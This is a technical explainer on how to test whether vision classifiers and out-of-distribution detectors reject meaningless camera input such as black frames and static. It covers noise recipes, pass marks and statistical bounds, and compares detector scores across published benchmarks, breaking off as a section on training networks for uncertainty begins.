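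Two other studies looked at what noise does inside vision transformers. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, fed white noise to the DINO family, models that learn from unlabeled images and that developers can build other systems on. The models' features formed smooth patterns across the image, such as waves or a gradient from top to bottom, rather than varying from patch to patch without order, as they would if the models merely passed the noise on. Part of the pattern recurred regardless of which noise the models received. The effect was faint in the original DINO but strong in its successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3.

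Lin and colleagues traced the difference to training. The later models learn partly by predicting the features of hidden patches, which rewards them for supplying content missing from the input. The researchers also trained networks from scratch with the same data and design, with and without this task. The networks trained with it kept the strong pattern up to the last layers, while the others largely lost it.

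*From Noise to Narrative* (2025) reports a related experiment on the vision transformer of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The researchers gave it 1.3 million images of Gaussian noise and used sparse autoencoders to break its internal values down into recurring components. They then ran 50,000 ordinary photographs through the model to see what these components respond to. In the deeper layers, the noise had activated components that stand for coherent visual concepts. The result is only partly stable, since two sets of autoencoders with different settings shared about 25% of their components in those layers.

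These findings complicate the account in which the signal fades and leaves only the biases. A pattern that recurs for every noise image resembles a built-in default answer, but there is no evidence that it leads to the best constant guess. Neither result measures confidence, so a classifier built on such features might be unsure about static or might give every frame of it the same confident label.

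Networks still in use can label nearly empty images with high confidence. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, found almost black, unrecognizable images that a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer labelled with about 98% confidence or more. But the researchers had to search for these images, and a random fault would be unlikely to produce one.

### When the cautious answer is "no defect"

Kang and colleagues describe the constant guess as maximally cautious, which is true when classes are balanced, but they rarely are in factory data. ImageNet's thousand classes are roughly equally common, so a network that fully reverted to the constant guess would give each class a probability of about 0.1%, far below the 38% threshold that Bitterwolf and colleagues found for their ImageNet networks.

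Suppose the inspection camera's classifier has two labels, "no defect" and "defect", and 99% of its training photographs show no defect. The table gives the average training error of several constant guesses.

| Probability always given to "no defect" | Average training error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.127 |
| 99% | 0.056 |
| 99.9% | 0.070 |

The best constant guess for this classifier is a 99% probability of "no defect". If a black frame makes it revert fully to that guess, it will return "no defect" with 99% confidence. A confidence threshold of 99.5% would reject the frame, but one of 97% would accept it.

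The 99% is in one sense correct, because it is the share of sound nuts on the belt. But an operator can't tell from a single confidence figure whether it is the result of an inspection or the factory's average. Rocha and colleagues make a similar point about networks that predict numbers. They consider falling back to a plausible constant more dangerous in some respects than an output that goes to extreme values, because the constant arouses less suspicion.

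A real classifier trained on such data may not behave like this. In the simplified networks that Kang and colleagues analysed mathematically, the final bias depends only on the training images closest to the boundary between the classes. It matches the constant guess if those images have the same mix of labels as the whole set. In a factory, the images near the boundary probably include far more than 1% defects, which would make the bias less lopsided. The builder can also repeat the defect images during training until both labels are equally common, which moves the best constant guess to 50%. Another option is to change what the network learns to predict so that the best constant guess is to abstain, as Kang and colleagues did in a further experiment.

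The builder of a network can test its response to an all-black frame directly instead of relying on these theories. A trained network normally gives identical outputs for identical inputs, so one black image is enough to find the label and confidence. Static is different every time, so a single image of it shows little about how the network will respond to other static.

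## How should testers build meaningless images and score the result?

Testing a vision system on static takes hundreds of images, and the result depends on how the tester makes them. Bitterwolf and colleagues published 17 recipes for simple synthetic images and call each one an out-of-distribution (OOD) unit test, after the small checks that any sound software should pass. Any good detector should reject these images, so failing a test reveals a definite weakness, but passing proves much less.

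They made 400 images from each recipe, matching the sizes and file formats of randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. Otherwise, a detector might react to an unusual size or a lack of compression instead of the content.

### Noise, colours, stripes and blobs

The table sorts the 17 tests into six groups and names the camera fault that each group most resembles. Bitterwolf and colleagues link only the black, white and grey images to a broken or covered camera. The other matches in the table are looser and are based on appearance alone.

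| Group | Tests | Nearest camera fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Uniform noise; Gaussian noise; noise in which every colour value is either zero or full | Amplified noise in the dark; bytes in the wrong order |
| Shuffled pixels | An ImageNet photograph with its pixels in random order | Scrambled memory |
| Single colours | Black; white; a random grey; a random colour | Covered lens; sun in the lens; empty buffer |
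| Stripes | Three stripes in random colours; three stripes in pure colours; 4 to 20 horizontal stripes; 4 to 20 vertical stripes | Severe banding |
| Smoothed noise | Three versions of blurred noise; blurred shuffled pixels | Thick condensation or grease on the lens |
| Blobs | Coloured patches on black | Drops or dirt on the lens |

Here are four of the recipes in full. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1.

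- Gaussian noise: pick a strength at random from 0.05, 0.075, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Draw every colour value of every pixel from a bell curve centred on 0.5, with that strength as its standard deviation. Cut off anything below 0 or above 1.
- Horizontal stripes: pick 4, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 at random and divide the image into that many stripes of equal height. Give each stripe its own random colour.
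- Smooth noise: pick a width of 10, 15, 25, 40, 60 or 85 pixels. Fill the image with uniform noise and blur it with a Gaussian filter of that width, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Then stretch the values so that the lowest in the image becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
- Blobs: set each colour value to 1 with a probability of 70% and to 0 otherwise. Blur the image with a Gaussian filter between 1.5 and 4 pixels wide, then set every value below 0.75 to 0.

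At a strength of 0.05, the Gaussian recipe gives an almost flat grey image with a faint grain. At 0.5, nearly a third of the values hit the limits and the image looks like harsh static. In the smooth noise recipe, a wide blur averages the noise to nearly even grey, and the last step stretches the tiny remaining differences into vivid clouds of colour. An image from a greasy lens would look much duller. The smooth colour version is probably closer to that, because 95% of its values stay within 0.1 to 0.3 of one random colour.

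None of the recipes reproduces the square blocks and smears that follow a lost packet, a picture that is good at the top and grey at the bottom, or the faint outlines that can survive when software swaps bytes. The striped images contain only stripes, whereas real banding lies over a picture. Every test uses single images, so none can reveal a frozen frame.

Testers also need to check the recipes against the camera's ordinary pictures. On a line that makes polished steel sheet, a flat grey image may show a perfect product, in which case the detector should accept it.

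### The pass mark

Bitterwolf and colleagues set the threshold at the usual level, where the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images, so it can't pass by rejecting everything. They suggest that a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the test's images, or at least 41 out of 400, but testers can choose a stricter limit. They report the number of failed tests, which should be zero for a strong detector.

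Testers do not average the tests, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose a detector accepts every black image and rejects every image in the other 16 tests. Its average false-acceptance rate is only 5.9% (100% divided by 17), but it will never detect a covered lens.

One of their results is close to this example. They combined an EfficientNetV2 network with relative Mahalanobis, a score based on how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. This detector accepted every white image and 16.5% of the smooth colour images, but passed the other 15 tests. Its average acceptance rate over all 17 tests is between 8% and 9%.

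Including photographs in the average makes the problem worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues also collected photographs of 64 kinds of object missing from ImageNet's list. If a tester averaged these 64 classes with the 17 unit tests, a total failure on black would add just 1.2 percentage points to the average. The researchers leave the unit tests out of the average they report for the photographs.

A count of failed tests doesn't show how badly a detector failed each one. The EfficientNetV2 detector failed two tests, one at a rate of 100% and the other at 16.5%, but each adds one to the count. A count also gives a failure on blobs the same weight as a failure on black frames, although few cameras will ever send blobs. The tester should therefore publish the rate for each test next to the count and say which faults the camera is likely to have.

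Black images need their own test, even when detectors are also tested on random colours and random greys. Only one random colour in a thousand has all three values in the darkest tenth of the range, so 400 random colours will usually include no near-black image. A test with random greys can also miss a failure on black, because a detector that wrongly accepts only the darkest 5% of greys would still pass easily. Bitterwolf and colleagues found detectors that mostly pass the test with random colours but fail completely on black.

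### How much do 400 images prove?

A detector that rejects all 400 images of uniform noise in a test may still have a true false-acceptance rate above zero. If that rate is p, the probability of rejecting all 400 independent images is (1 − p)^400. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.75%, so the tester can rule out any higher rate with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of images gives nearly the same upper limit.

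In the factory example, where a bad connection produces 20 static images a day, a rate of 0.75% would mean about one accepted image a week. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 images with no acceptances. A program can generate those quickly, but the bound applies only to images generated the same way, and real static may differ from them.

The common formula for a margin of error breaks down when there are no acceptances. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024), in *Monitizer*, describe a tool that automates this kind of testing, and they give the formula as

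p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured rate and n the number of images. If p is zero, the margin is zero as well, as though 400 images had proved the detector perfect. Near the pass mark the formula works well. A detector that accepts exactly 40 of 400 images has a measured rate of 10%, with a range from 7.1% to 12.9%.

If the test allows acceptances on up to 10% of 400 images, a detector with a true acceptance rate of 12% would still pass about one time in eight because of sampling error. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10% should allow no more than 29 acceptances out of 400.

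All of these figures assume that the images are independent, but the black ones are not. They differ only in size and file format, so they become identical once the software resizes them for the network. The detector then gives them all the same score and accepts either all or none. In the results of Bitterwolf and colleagues for pretrained convolutional networks, every figure for black is 0% or 100%. The black images are in effect a sample of one, as are the white ones, so the test shows how the detector treats pure black or pure white but not how it treats a nearly black or nearly white frame.

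An ordinary image file can store 256 shades of grey, so the grey test's 400 random greys include many duplicates and cover only about 200 shades on average. Running all 256 would be simpler. The tester would then know the answer for every flat grey and would need no statistics.

Averaging across settings can also hide a failure. Each of the seven strengths of Gaussian noise gets about 57 images. If a detector accepts 60% of the images at one strength and none at the others, its overall rate is 8.6%, and it passes. Recording the result for each strength avoids this, but even if a detector accepts none of the 57 images at one strength, its true acceptance rate there could still be as high as about 5%. Generating more images lowers that limit.

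### Creating the fault at its source

The easiest way to simulate a black frame is to fill the network's input with zeros, but the real software may deliver a green frame instead. Static that a tester generates at the network's input size can also be much harsher than real static, which the software softens when it shrinks the picture.

The tester should therefore create each fault as early in the chain as possible and let the real software do the rest:

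1. For a blocked lens, put a cap on the camera and record what arrives, at several brightness settings.
2. For a bad connection, record the compressed video, delete packets from the recording, and play it through the normal decoder.
3. For a lost camera, pull out the plug while the system is running.
4. For a software error, swap the bytes or skip the colour reconstruction in the raw data, before any resizing.
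5. At the end of each run, save the exact array of numbers that the network received.

The saved arrays show which faults the system turns into a black frame, which into a green frame, and which into a repeat of the last good frame. Synthetic tests are still useful alongside them because they are easy to make, exact and the same for everyone.

A recording from a capped camera also gives testers a sample of different images for the black test, since the grain varies slightly from frame to frame. But 400 frames recorded at 25 frames a second cover only 16 seconds from one camera, so they are nearly identical. Ten recordings from different cameras, at different temperatures and brightness settings, are more useful than thousands of frames from one recording.

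### From a corrupted image to a meaningless one

Most faults vary in severity, and testing only at full strength shows nothing about how a system handles milder ones. Azeem and colleagues point out that noise must be strong enough to turn a good image into an out-of-distribution (OOD) one. If the noise is too weak, the system can still read the image, and a detector is right to accept it.

For the inspection camera, the tester could take photos of nuts with known labels, half sound and half bent, and add noise in steps until nothing is visible. At each step, the tester records how many labels the classifier gets right and how many photos the detector rejects. The dangerous steps are those where the classifier does no better than chance but the detector still accepts most photos.

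The tester can ask people to label the pictures to find out where they become meaningless. If half the nuts are sound and half are bent, guessing is right half the time, so a step at which people score 50% is a good candidate. A machine might still detect something that people miss, so the tester can also train a new classifier on pictures with that amount of noise. If it too scores about 50% on pictures it wasn't trained on, they probably contain no usable information.

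The scoring has to change along this range. Guille-Escuret and colleagues score damaged images in two ways in their benchmark, BROAD. Distribution shift detection covers all the damaged images, while error detection compares only those the classifier mislabelled with undamaged images it labelled correctly.

Suppose oil mist affects 100 photographs, and the classifier still labels 80 of them correctly. The table compares a detector that rejects only the 20 mislabelled photographs with one that rejects all 100.

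| | Rejects the 20 mislabelled pictures | Rejects all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| False-acceptance rate under distribution shift detection | 80% | 0% |
| False-acceptance rate under error detection | 0% | 0% |
| Correctly labelled pictures lost | 0 | 80 |

For the factory, the detector that rejects only the mislabelled pictures is better, because the other one needlessly sends 80 correctly labelled nuts to the bench. Distribution shift detection wrongly ranks the other detector higher. Error detection rates them equal because it ignores the 80 pictures on which they differ. For corrupted images, a tester should use error detection and also report the number in the last row.

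Testers should count every accepted meaningless image as an error, whatever the label. Suppose the inspection camera's classifier calls 400 black frames "sound" and 99% of the nuts are sound. Scoring by error detection would drop about 396 of the frames as correctly labelled, leaving four to judge the detector by.

### Keeping some images out of training

A developer who knows the 17 recipes can train a detector on them, and it may then recognize images made from those recipes but not meaningless images in general. Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested detectors on new classes, corrupted photographs, synthetic pictures, pictures with two known objects, and images altered by an attacker. They concluded that the methods reliably catch only the kinds of unusual image their designers anticipated. With a vision transformer, for example, one score did best of all on corrupted photographs but worse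 than chance on pictures with two known objects.

The tester should therefore withhold whole groups of images from the developer rather than single recipes. Two of the smoothed noise tests differ only in whether the software stretches the three colours together or separately, so training a network on one is practically training it on the other. The tester could, for example, let the developer use pixel noise and single colours, then test on stripes, smoothed noise and blobs. With six groups and enough computing time, one can also train six times, leaving out a different group each time.

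If a detector fails on a withheld group, the developer will want to add that group to the training images. That may well improve the product, but the tester then has to create a new group that the detector hasn't trained on.

The same caution applies to tuning. Most detectors have settings besides the threshold, and Monitizer can search for good values automatically. The user supplies a network and a set of good images, and the tool damages copies of the images by changing the light or contrast, blurring, rotating, inverting the colours or adding noise. It then tries settings for any of 19 detectors to meet a goal such as catching as many blurred images as possible while accepting at least 70% of good ones. It tunes on one set of damaged images and reports results on another.

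The tuning and test sets can still contain the same kind of damage. If the tool tunes a detector on Gaussian noise and tests it on fresh Gaussian noise, the result shows little about other static, so the user should tune on some kinds of damage and test on others. The user should also set the goal carefully. Requiring the detector to accept at least 70% of good pictures may be fine in a demonstration, but on a belt with 10,000 good pictures a day it would permit 3,000 false rejections.

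Azeem and colleagues, like Bitterwolf and colleagues, report results separately for each kind of damage, because they consider an average opaque and possibly biased. In their demonstration on handwritten digits, the score that did best on Gaussian noise did worst on digits with inverted colours. The tool saves a lot of work for noise and blur, but users would have to supply their own recordings of lost packets and covered lenses.

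### Testing sequences and the system's response

A false-acceptance rate for single images does not show how long a fault goes unnoticed. Suppose the system raises an alarm after five rejections in a row, and its detector just meets the pass mark by rejecting 90% of static frames. If its mistakes are independent, the alarm comes after about seven frames on average instead of five, which is a small delay for a cable that stays loose. But the bad plug that spoils two frames at a time never sets off the alarm, and at least one of the two frames gets a label in 19% of cases. A 10% pass mark is therefore lenient for short faults and adequate for long ones, as long as the mistakes are independent. With pure black frames, they are not.

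To measure this, the tester needs sequences of frames. A useful set would cover a camera that goes black and stays black, a connection that ruins two frames every minute, a picture that slowly fades, and a good frame that repeats while the belt moves on. Each sequence should begin and end with normal pictures, so the test also shows whether the system recovers. Possenti and colleagues' fault toolkit could supply some of these sequences. For each one, the tester records the time from the first bad frame to the alarm and the number of labels the system issued in between.

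Finally, the tester should check how the whole system responds. A detector can reject all 400 noise images while the factory keeps packing bent nuts, because the surrounding program might treat each rejection as a temporary error and reuse the previous label, or send its warning to an address that nobody reads. Before each sequence, the tester should write down what the log, the gate, the operator's screen and the belt ought to do, then watch them all during the run. If the log records a nut as "sound" when no camera saw it, the system has failed the test, regardless of the detector's score.

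### Are these tests too easy?

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that surprisingly many combinations of network and detector fail at least some of the 17 tests, including combinations that do well on photographs. The networks they tested date from 2023 or earlier. These results suggest that a benchmark with images as simple as black rectangles is useful, even if detectors have more trouble with unfamiliar objects that look like familiar ones.

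A newer benchmark, *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), gives indirect support. It contains photographs of grains, nuts, sweets, stones and other small items taken in an industrial sorting machine. Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 detection methods on the images and concluded that reliable detection remains unsolved, even for images that seem easy because they look nothing like the goods being sorted. Most of those images show real objects, so this is limited evidence about black frames in particular. The researchers still thought simple images worth including, and each of the four sorting tasks comes with 12,500 synthetic images in 25 classes.

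The objection that developers can easily train for the tests is stronger, and they may not even need to train. A single line of code that rejects any picture whose pixels are all identical would pass the black, white, grey and random colour tests. If the camera sends flat pictures when it fails, that line is a good fix and the developer should keep it. But a capped lens usually leaves some grain in the picture, so the pixels differ and the rule would let the frame through. Testers could quickly find this gap by using a recording from the capped camera.

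## Which detectors notice a meaningless image, and why do some miss a black one?

A simple confidence threshold often catches a black frame, but some more elaborate detectors miss it, including several that are better at spotting photographs of unfamiliar objects. The difference depends on what each detector measures. For every score below, a high value means the image looks normal.

### Two scores from the logits

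Papers call confidence the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. The energy score adds up the exponentials of the logits and takes the natural logarithm of the sum:

confidence = max(p(1), …, p(N))

energy score = log(e^(y_1) + e^(y_2) + … + e^(y_N))

The sum is the denominator of softmax, and its logarithm is always a little above the largest logit. The energy score therefore keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Some papers negate the score, so normal images have low energy. Here are both scores for the inspection camera's invented logits.

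| Input | Logits | Confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a sound nut | 4, 1, 0 | 93.6% | 4.07 |
| Black frame | 1.0, 0.2, −0.5 | 59.8% | 1.51 |
| Static | −6, −9, −10 | 93.6% | −5.93 |

Confidence cannot separate the static from the clear photograph, but their energy scores differ by 10. An energy threshold of 2 would reject both bad images.

This works only if static produces low logits. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Halt the Hallucination* that noise with sharp contrasts can produce very strong responses inside a network. They show that if every label responds equally to the strength of the features, the energy score rises in proportion to that strength. Harsh static can then score as more normal than a faint photograph.

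### Five scores from the features

The other scores use the features, the list of numbers the network computes just before the logits. Let h be the features of a new image and m_c the average features of the training images in class c.

The Mahalanobis score measures how far h is from the nearest class average:

d_c = (h − m_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m_c)

Mahalanobis score = −(smallest d_c)

The matrix Σ, which all classes share, describes how much the features vary around their class averages and which features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives a deviation more weight in directions where the training images vary less.

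Relative Mahalanobis subtracts a second distance, d_all, which is the distance from h to the average of all training images regardless of class. It has its own matrix for the spread around that average:

relative Mahalanobis score = −(smallest d_c − d_all)

The subtraction should remove peculiarities that have nothing to do with the classes, such as unusual lighting.

The nearest-neighbour method divides h by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared values, so that only its direction matters. It does the same to the features of every training image. The score is minus the distance from the rescaled h to the K-th closest of these. Bitterwolf and colleagues set K to 1,000.

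Cosine similarity also ignores length. It is 1 if h points in exactly the same direction as a class average and 0 if the two are at right angles:

cosine score = max over c of (h · m_c) / (length of h × length of m_c)

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits in four steps:

1. Find the main directions in which the training features lie, after a fixed shift.
2. Measure the length of the part of h that lies outside those directions.
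3. Multiply that length by a constant to get an extra logit for "none of these". The constant makes the average extra logit on training images equal to their average largest logit.
4. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the extra one. The score is minus the probability of "none of these".

An invented example with two features shows how Mahalanobis and cosine can disagree. Suppose the first feature responds to smooth rims and the second to kinks. Three photographs of sound nuts have the features (2, 0), (6, 0) and (10, 0), because the light varies in strength. Three photographs of bent nuts have (0, 2), (0, 6) and (0, 10). The class averages are (6, 0) and (0, 6). Within the classes, each feature has a pooled variance of 5.33, and the two features do not vary together. A black frame has the features (3, 2).

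| Image | Features | Mahalanobis score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound nut, weak light | 2, 0 | −3.00 | 1.00 |
| Sound nut, average light | 6, 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Sound nut, strong light | 10, 0 | −3.00 | 1.00 |
| Black frame | 3, 2 | −2.44 | 0.83 |

For the black frame, the Mahalanobis calculation gives ((3 − 6)² + (2 − 0)²) / 5.33 = 2.44. Any Mahalanobis threshold that accepts all six photographs also accepts the black frame, but a cosine threshold of 0.95 rejects it.

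The black frame's value of 2 for the second feature should be suspicious, because that feature is zero for every sound nut. But the feature varies widely among bent nuts, and both classes share one covariance matrix Σ, so the deviation counts for little even when the score compares the black frame with sound nuts.

### What happened on 26 networks

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran their 17 tests on these scores, using 26 networks that sort images into ImageNet's thousand categories. Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM each failed more than one test on at least 21 of the 26 networks. Cosine similarity failed more than one test on only seven.

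The next table covers nine of these networks. Five are convolutional networks first trained on larger image collections, and four are transformers trained only on the thousand categories. The last column gives the share of natural photographs of unfamiliar objects that each score accepted, calculated from the figures for each network.

| Score | Networks on which it accepted black images | Natural photographs accepted, average |
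|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0 of 9 | 62% |
| Energy | 0 of 9 | 64% |
| Nearest neighbours | 2 of 9 | 67% |
| Cosine | 2 of 9 | 59% |
| Mahalanobis | 6 of 9 | 62% |
| ViM | 6 of 9 | 58% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 7 of 9 | 55% |

Relative Mahalanobis was the best of the seven detectors on photographs and the worst on black images. Someone who chose a detector only by its results on photographs would have picked the one most likely to miss a covered lens.

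The photographs are a much harder test. They include a fur seal that looks like a sea lion and doughnuts that look like bagels. Even the best score accepted more than half of the photographs on average. A black image doesn't resemble anything in ImageNet in this way, so the failures on it are more surprising.

### The same score on different networks

Whether a score catches a black frame depends heavily on the network. With ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, trained only on the thousand categories of ImageNet-1K, both Mahalanobis and ViM accepted every black, white and grey image, every image of a single random colour, and nearly all the horizontal stripes. With a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,800 categories, Mahalanobis accepted no black, white or grey images. It was also the best detector on photographs, accepting 27.5% of them.

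Pretraining on the larger collection helped ConvNeXt only in part. Mahalanobis then accepted 2.8% of the random colours and no horizontal stripes, but it still accepted every black, white and grey image. ViM did almost the same, although on this network it did better than confidence on photographs, accepting 41.5% of them where confidence accepted 47.2%. Even with the pretrained vision transformer, ViM accepted every white image and 46% of the greys, though it rejected black.

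Pretraining on more data did not prevent these failures either. An EfficientNet pretrained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million images, failed 15 tests with Mahalanobis and 16 with ViM, but none when the detector used the classifier's confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues trust Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM only with vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the BiT networks, and a pretrained EfficientNetV2, although relative Mahalanobis missed the white images on EfficientNetV2.

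The usual ranking of detectors was reversed on BiT-m, a residual network also pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Confidence failed 11 of the 17 tests, while Mahalanobis, ViM, nearest neighbours and cosine failed none. Confidence rejected every black and grey image but failed on noise and patterns, accepting about half of the Gaussian noise, 81% of the photographs with shuffled pixels, and 93% of those that were also blurred. The usual advice to start with confidence would therefore be poor advice for someone using this network with a noisy camera.

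Cosine and nearest-neighbour scores are also unsafe to choose without testing. On two DeiT3 vision transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K, both scores accepted the black images. On another transformer, the nearest-neighbour score rejected the black images but accepted more than 80% of the Gaussian noise images.

Adding a correction to a score can make it much worse. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before the energy score is computed. On the pretrained EfficientNetV2, the energy score failed 4 tests without ReAct and 14 with it. On the pretrained ConvNeXt, ReAct reduced the failures from 1 to 0.

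A system can use two scores and reject an image if either one is too low. On BiT-m, adding Mahalanobis to confidence would fix all 11 failures. On the ConvNeXt without pretraining, confidence would catch the black, white and grey images that Mahalanobis accepts. But on that model confidence accepted 60.5% of the horizontal stripe images and Mahalanobis accepted 87.5%, so at least 48% would pass both. If each score rejects 5% of good images, the two together can reject up to 10%, unless the builder lowers both thresholds.

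### How an empty image can land among normal ones

These results show which detectors accept a black image, but not why. The explanations that follow are conjectures based on the formulas.

The invented example suggests one reason a detector might miss a black frame. If the frame produces weak features, they may lie between the classes, close enough to one of the averages to pass. A shared Σ makes this more likely when photographs differ greatly in feature strength. Kang and colleagues' account of fading signals is consistent with this. If the biases dominate the last layers, they determine where the black frame's features lie, and whether that point is among the normal photographs depends on chance in training.

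This would fit the results for the pretrained ConvNeXt, where Mahalanobis accepted all greys from black to white but hardly any random colours. In that network, flat greys of different brightness may produce nearly the same features, while colours produce different ones.

ViM can also fail when features are weak. The clear photograph has logits of 4, 1 and 0. An extra logit of 4 would be typical for a good image like this, because ViM scales the extra logit to match the largest ordinary one on average. "None of these" then gets a probability of 48%. The black frame has logits of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5. If only a short part of its feature vector lies outside the main directions, giving an extra logit of 1, the probability of "none of these" is 37%, and ViM ranks the black frame as more normal than the photograph.

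Relative Mahalanobis can also accept a very distant image, because its score depends only on the difference between two distances. Suppose an image lies at a distance of 500 from the nearest class and 495 from the average of all images. Both distances are enormous, but the score is only −5, so the image may pass. Results from two networks are consistent with this explanation. On the pretrained EfficientNetV2, plain Mahalanobis rejected the white images and relative Mahalanobis accepted them. The same happened with the black images on a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K.

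Cosine and nearest neighbours ignore the length of h but still accepted black images on the two DeiT3 networks, so weak features cannot fully explain the misses. On those networks, the features of a black image must have pointed in a similar direction to those of ordinary photographs. A builder can investigate this by measuring the feature length of a single black image and its distance to each class, then comparing them with the values for good photographs.

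A detector can also fail the opposite way, catching black images but missing noise. On BiT-m, the energy score rejected every black image but accepted 87% of the blurred images with shuffled pixels. Peng and colleagues' argument would explain this if the noise produced strong features and the black images weak ones.

### When simple images look probable

Older detectors based on generative models also had trouble with simple images, but for a different reason. These models learn to estimate how probable an entire image is, and in the late 2010s researchers hoped to use them to recognize strange images. But models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on, and images of a single colour could score even higher.

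Many of these models predict an image one value at a time, using the earlier values to predict the next. In a flat image, every value is easy to predict. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the model gives each correct value a probability of 1/2 in a flat image and 1/16 in a photograph, the flat image comes out 2^9216 times more probable, even if it looks nothing like the training photographs. Static gets a very low probability because none of its values can be predicted from the earlier ones.

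Later methods corrected for how simple an image is, for instance by using its compressed file size. Without this correction, a detector that uses probabilities may catch a noisy camera and miss a covered one.

### Newer results from a sorting machine

The networks Bitterwolf and colleagues tested all classify everyday photographs. Krumpl and colleagues provide newer figures from a setting much closer to the inspection camera, with industrial photographs that each show one small object on an even blue background. They trained two small network designs, a ResNet18 and a compact transformer, three times on each of four sorting tasks, for a total of 24 networks.

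The table shows the average share of Krumpl and colleagues' synthetic images that seven of the 22 detectors accepted. The second threshold accepts 99% of good images instead of 95%. The researchers argue for it because losing 5% of good products is usually unacceptable in practice. On a belt with 10,000 good images a day, it would reduce false rejections from 500 to 100.

| Score | Accepted at the 95% threshold | Accepted at the 99% threshold |
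|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| ViM | 14.1% | 23.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 20.3% | 35.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 23.7% | 32.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 27.1% | 36.7% |
| Energy | 53.8% | 68.9% |
| Confidence | 62.4% | 79.7% |

GRAM uses features from several layers of the network instead of only the last ones. In each layer, it multiplies the responses of pairs of channels to measure which patterns occur together, then checks whether the products stay within the range seen in training.

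Confidence and energy did far worse here than the distance scores, although they were the only scores in the earlier table that never accepted a black image. The two sets of results may not conflict, because Krumpl and colleagues report averages over 25 kinds of image. At least six of the 25 are a single flat colour (black, white, red, green, blue and a random colour). A detector that accepted all six and nothing else would average 24%, almost exactly the Mahalanobis figure, so we can't tell from the average whether Mahalanobis caught the black images.

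At the 95% threshold, GRAM accepted an average of 0.44% of images across 600 combinations (25 kinds of image on 24 networks). That is equivalent to accepting every image in 2.6 combinations, so GRAM can have accepted all the black images on at most two of the 24 networks. The table gives no such guarantee for any other detector.

The training photographs may explain part of the difference between confidence and the distance scores. Krumpl and colleagues found that the classes form tighter, better separated groups in their networks' features than in those of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They suggest that this favours scores that compare features with the training images. Their advantage over confidence and similar scores shrank as the number of classes grew, and on the task with 324 classes, some methods that adjust the features or weights overtook Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours and ViM.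 A factory classifier with three labels resembles the smaller tasks.

Larger networks did not reliably make the confidence-based detector reject synthetic images. On the almond task, it accepted 85% of them with a small ConvNeXt trained from scratch, 36% with the same design pretrained on ImageNet, and 86% with a pretrained vision transformer of ordinary size. GRAM accepted at most 5.3% with any of the five larger or pretrained networks tested.

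Success with synthetic images did not carry over to real objects. On the almond task, GRAM with the ResNet18 accepted 91% of the wood pellets and 58% of the cigarette butts, so a sorting machine using it would detect a dead camera but still let wood into the almonds.

### Rejecting an image before the last layer

Peng and colleagues propose cascaded early rejection, which checks an image at several depths in the network. If the image fails any check, processing stops before it reaches the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, this reduced computation by between 18% and 32%, depending on the detector they combined it with.

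The first check measures fine detail in an early layer. It applies a Laplacian filter, which usually multiplies each value by four and subtracts its four neighbours. The result is zero on an even surface and large at an edge or a speck. The score averages the logarithm of this response over the channels that respond most. A later check replaces the logits in the energy formula with cosine similarities to the classes, so that noise cannot pass just by producing strong features.

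To test the method on camera faults, they damaged the whole CIFAR-100 test set in three ways: with sensor faults (dead pixels and stripes), environmental faults (fog and low exposure), and transmission faults (heavy compression combined with patches of noise). The table gives the share of damaged images that each detector accepted.

| Detector | Sensor faults | Fog and low exposure | Transmission faults |
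|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 61.8% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| Energy | 40.1% | 66.8% | 78.5% |
| PALM | 25.6% | 8.1% | 61.3% |
| Cascaded early rejection | 3.3% | 5.8% | 28.3% |

The main CIFAR-100 result of Peng and colleagues matches the gain they report for adding their checks to PALM, so PALM, which trains a network specially for detection, is the fairest comparison. The improvement on sensor faults is large, but more than a quarter of the transmission faults still went undetected. The paper's figures need some caution, because it reports PALM's average over the three columns as 48.5%, while the mean of those columns is 31.7%.

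Many of these images are probably corrupted rather than meaningless, because most photographs are still recognizable with a few dead pixels or stripes. A factory might not want a detector that rejects 97% of them, because the belt would stop if one row of the sensor died, even though the classifier could still tell a bent nut from a sound one.

The tests included no blank frames. A perfectly flat image should give the first check almost no response, far below that of any photograph, so the check would reject it if the accepted range has a lower limit. The closest evidence comes from MNIST's handwritten digits, which are mostly black. The full method accepted 0.05% of them, compared with 34% for PALM and 88% for confidence. Nearly all the digits passed the first check but failed the second, which compares the direction of their features with the known classes.

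## Can a network be trained to be unsure about meaningless images?

Most of the detectors above leave the network as it is and look for signs that an input is strange. A builder can also train the network to assign almost equal probabilities to all labels when the input is static, which a simple confidence threshold can then detect. This works almost perfectly for the kind of noise used in training and barely reduces accuracy. It is less clear how well it works on other meaningless images.

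### A penalty for confidence on noise

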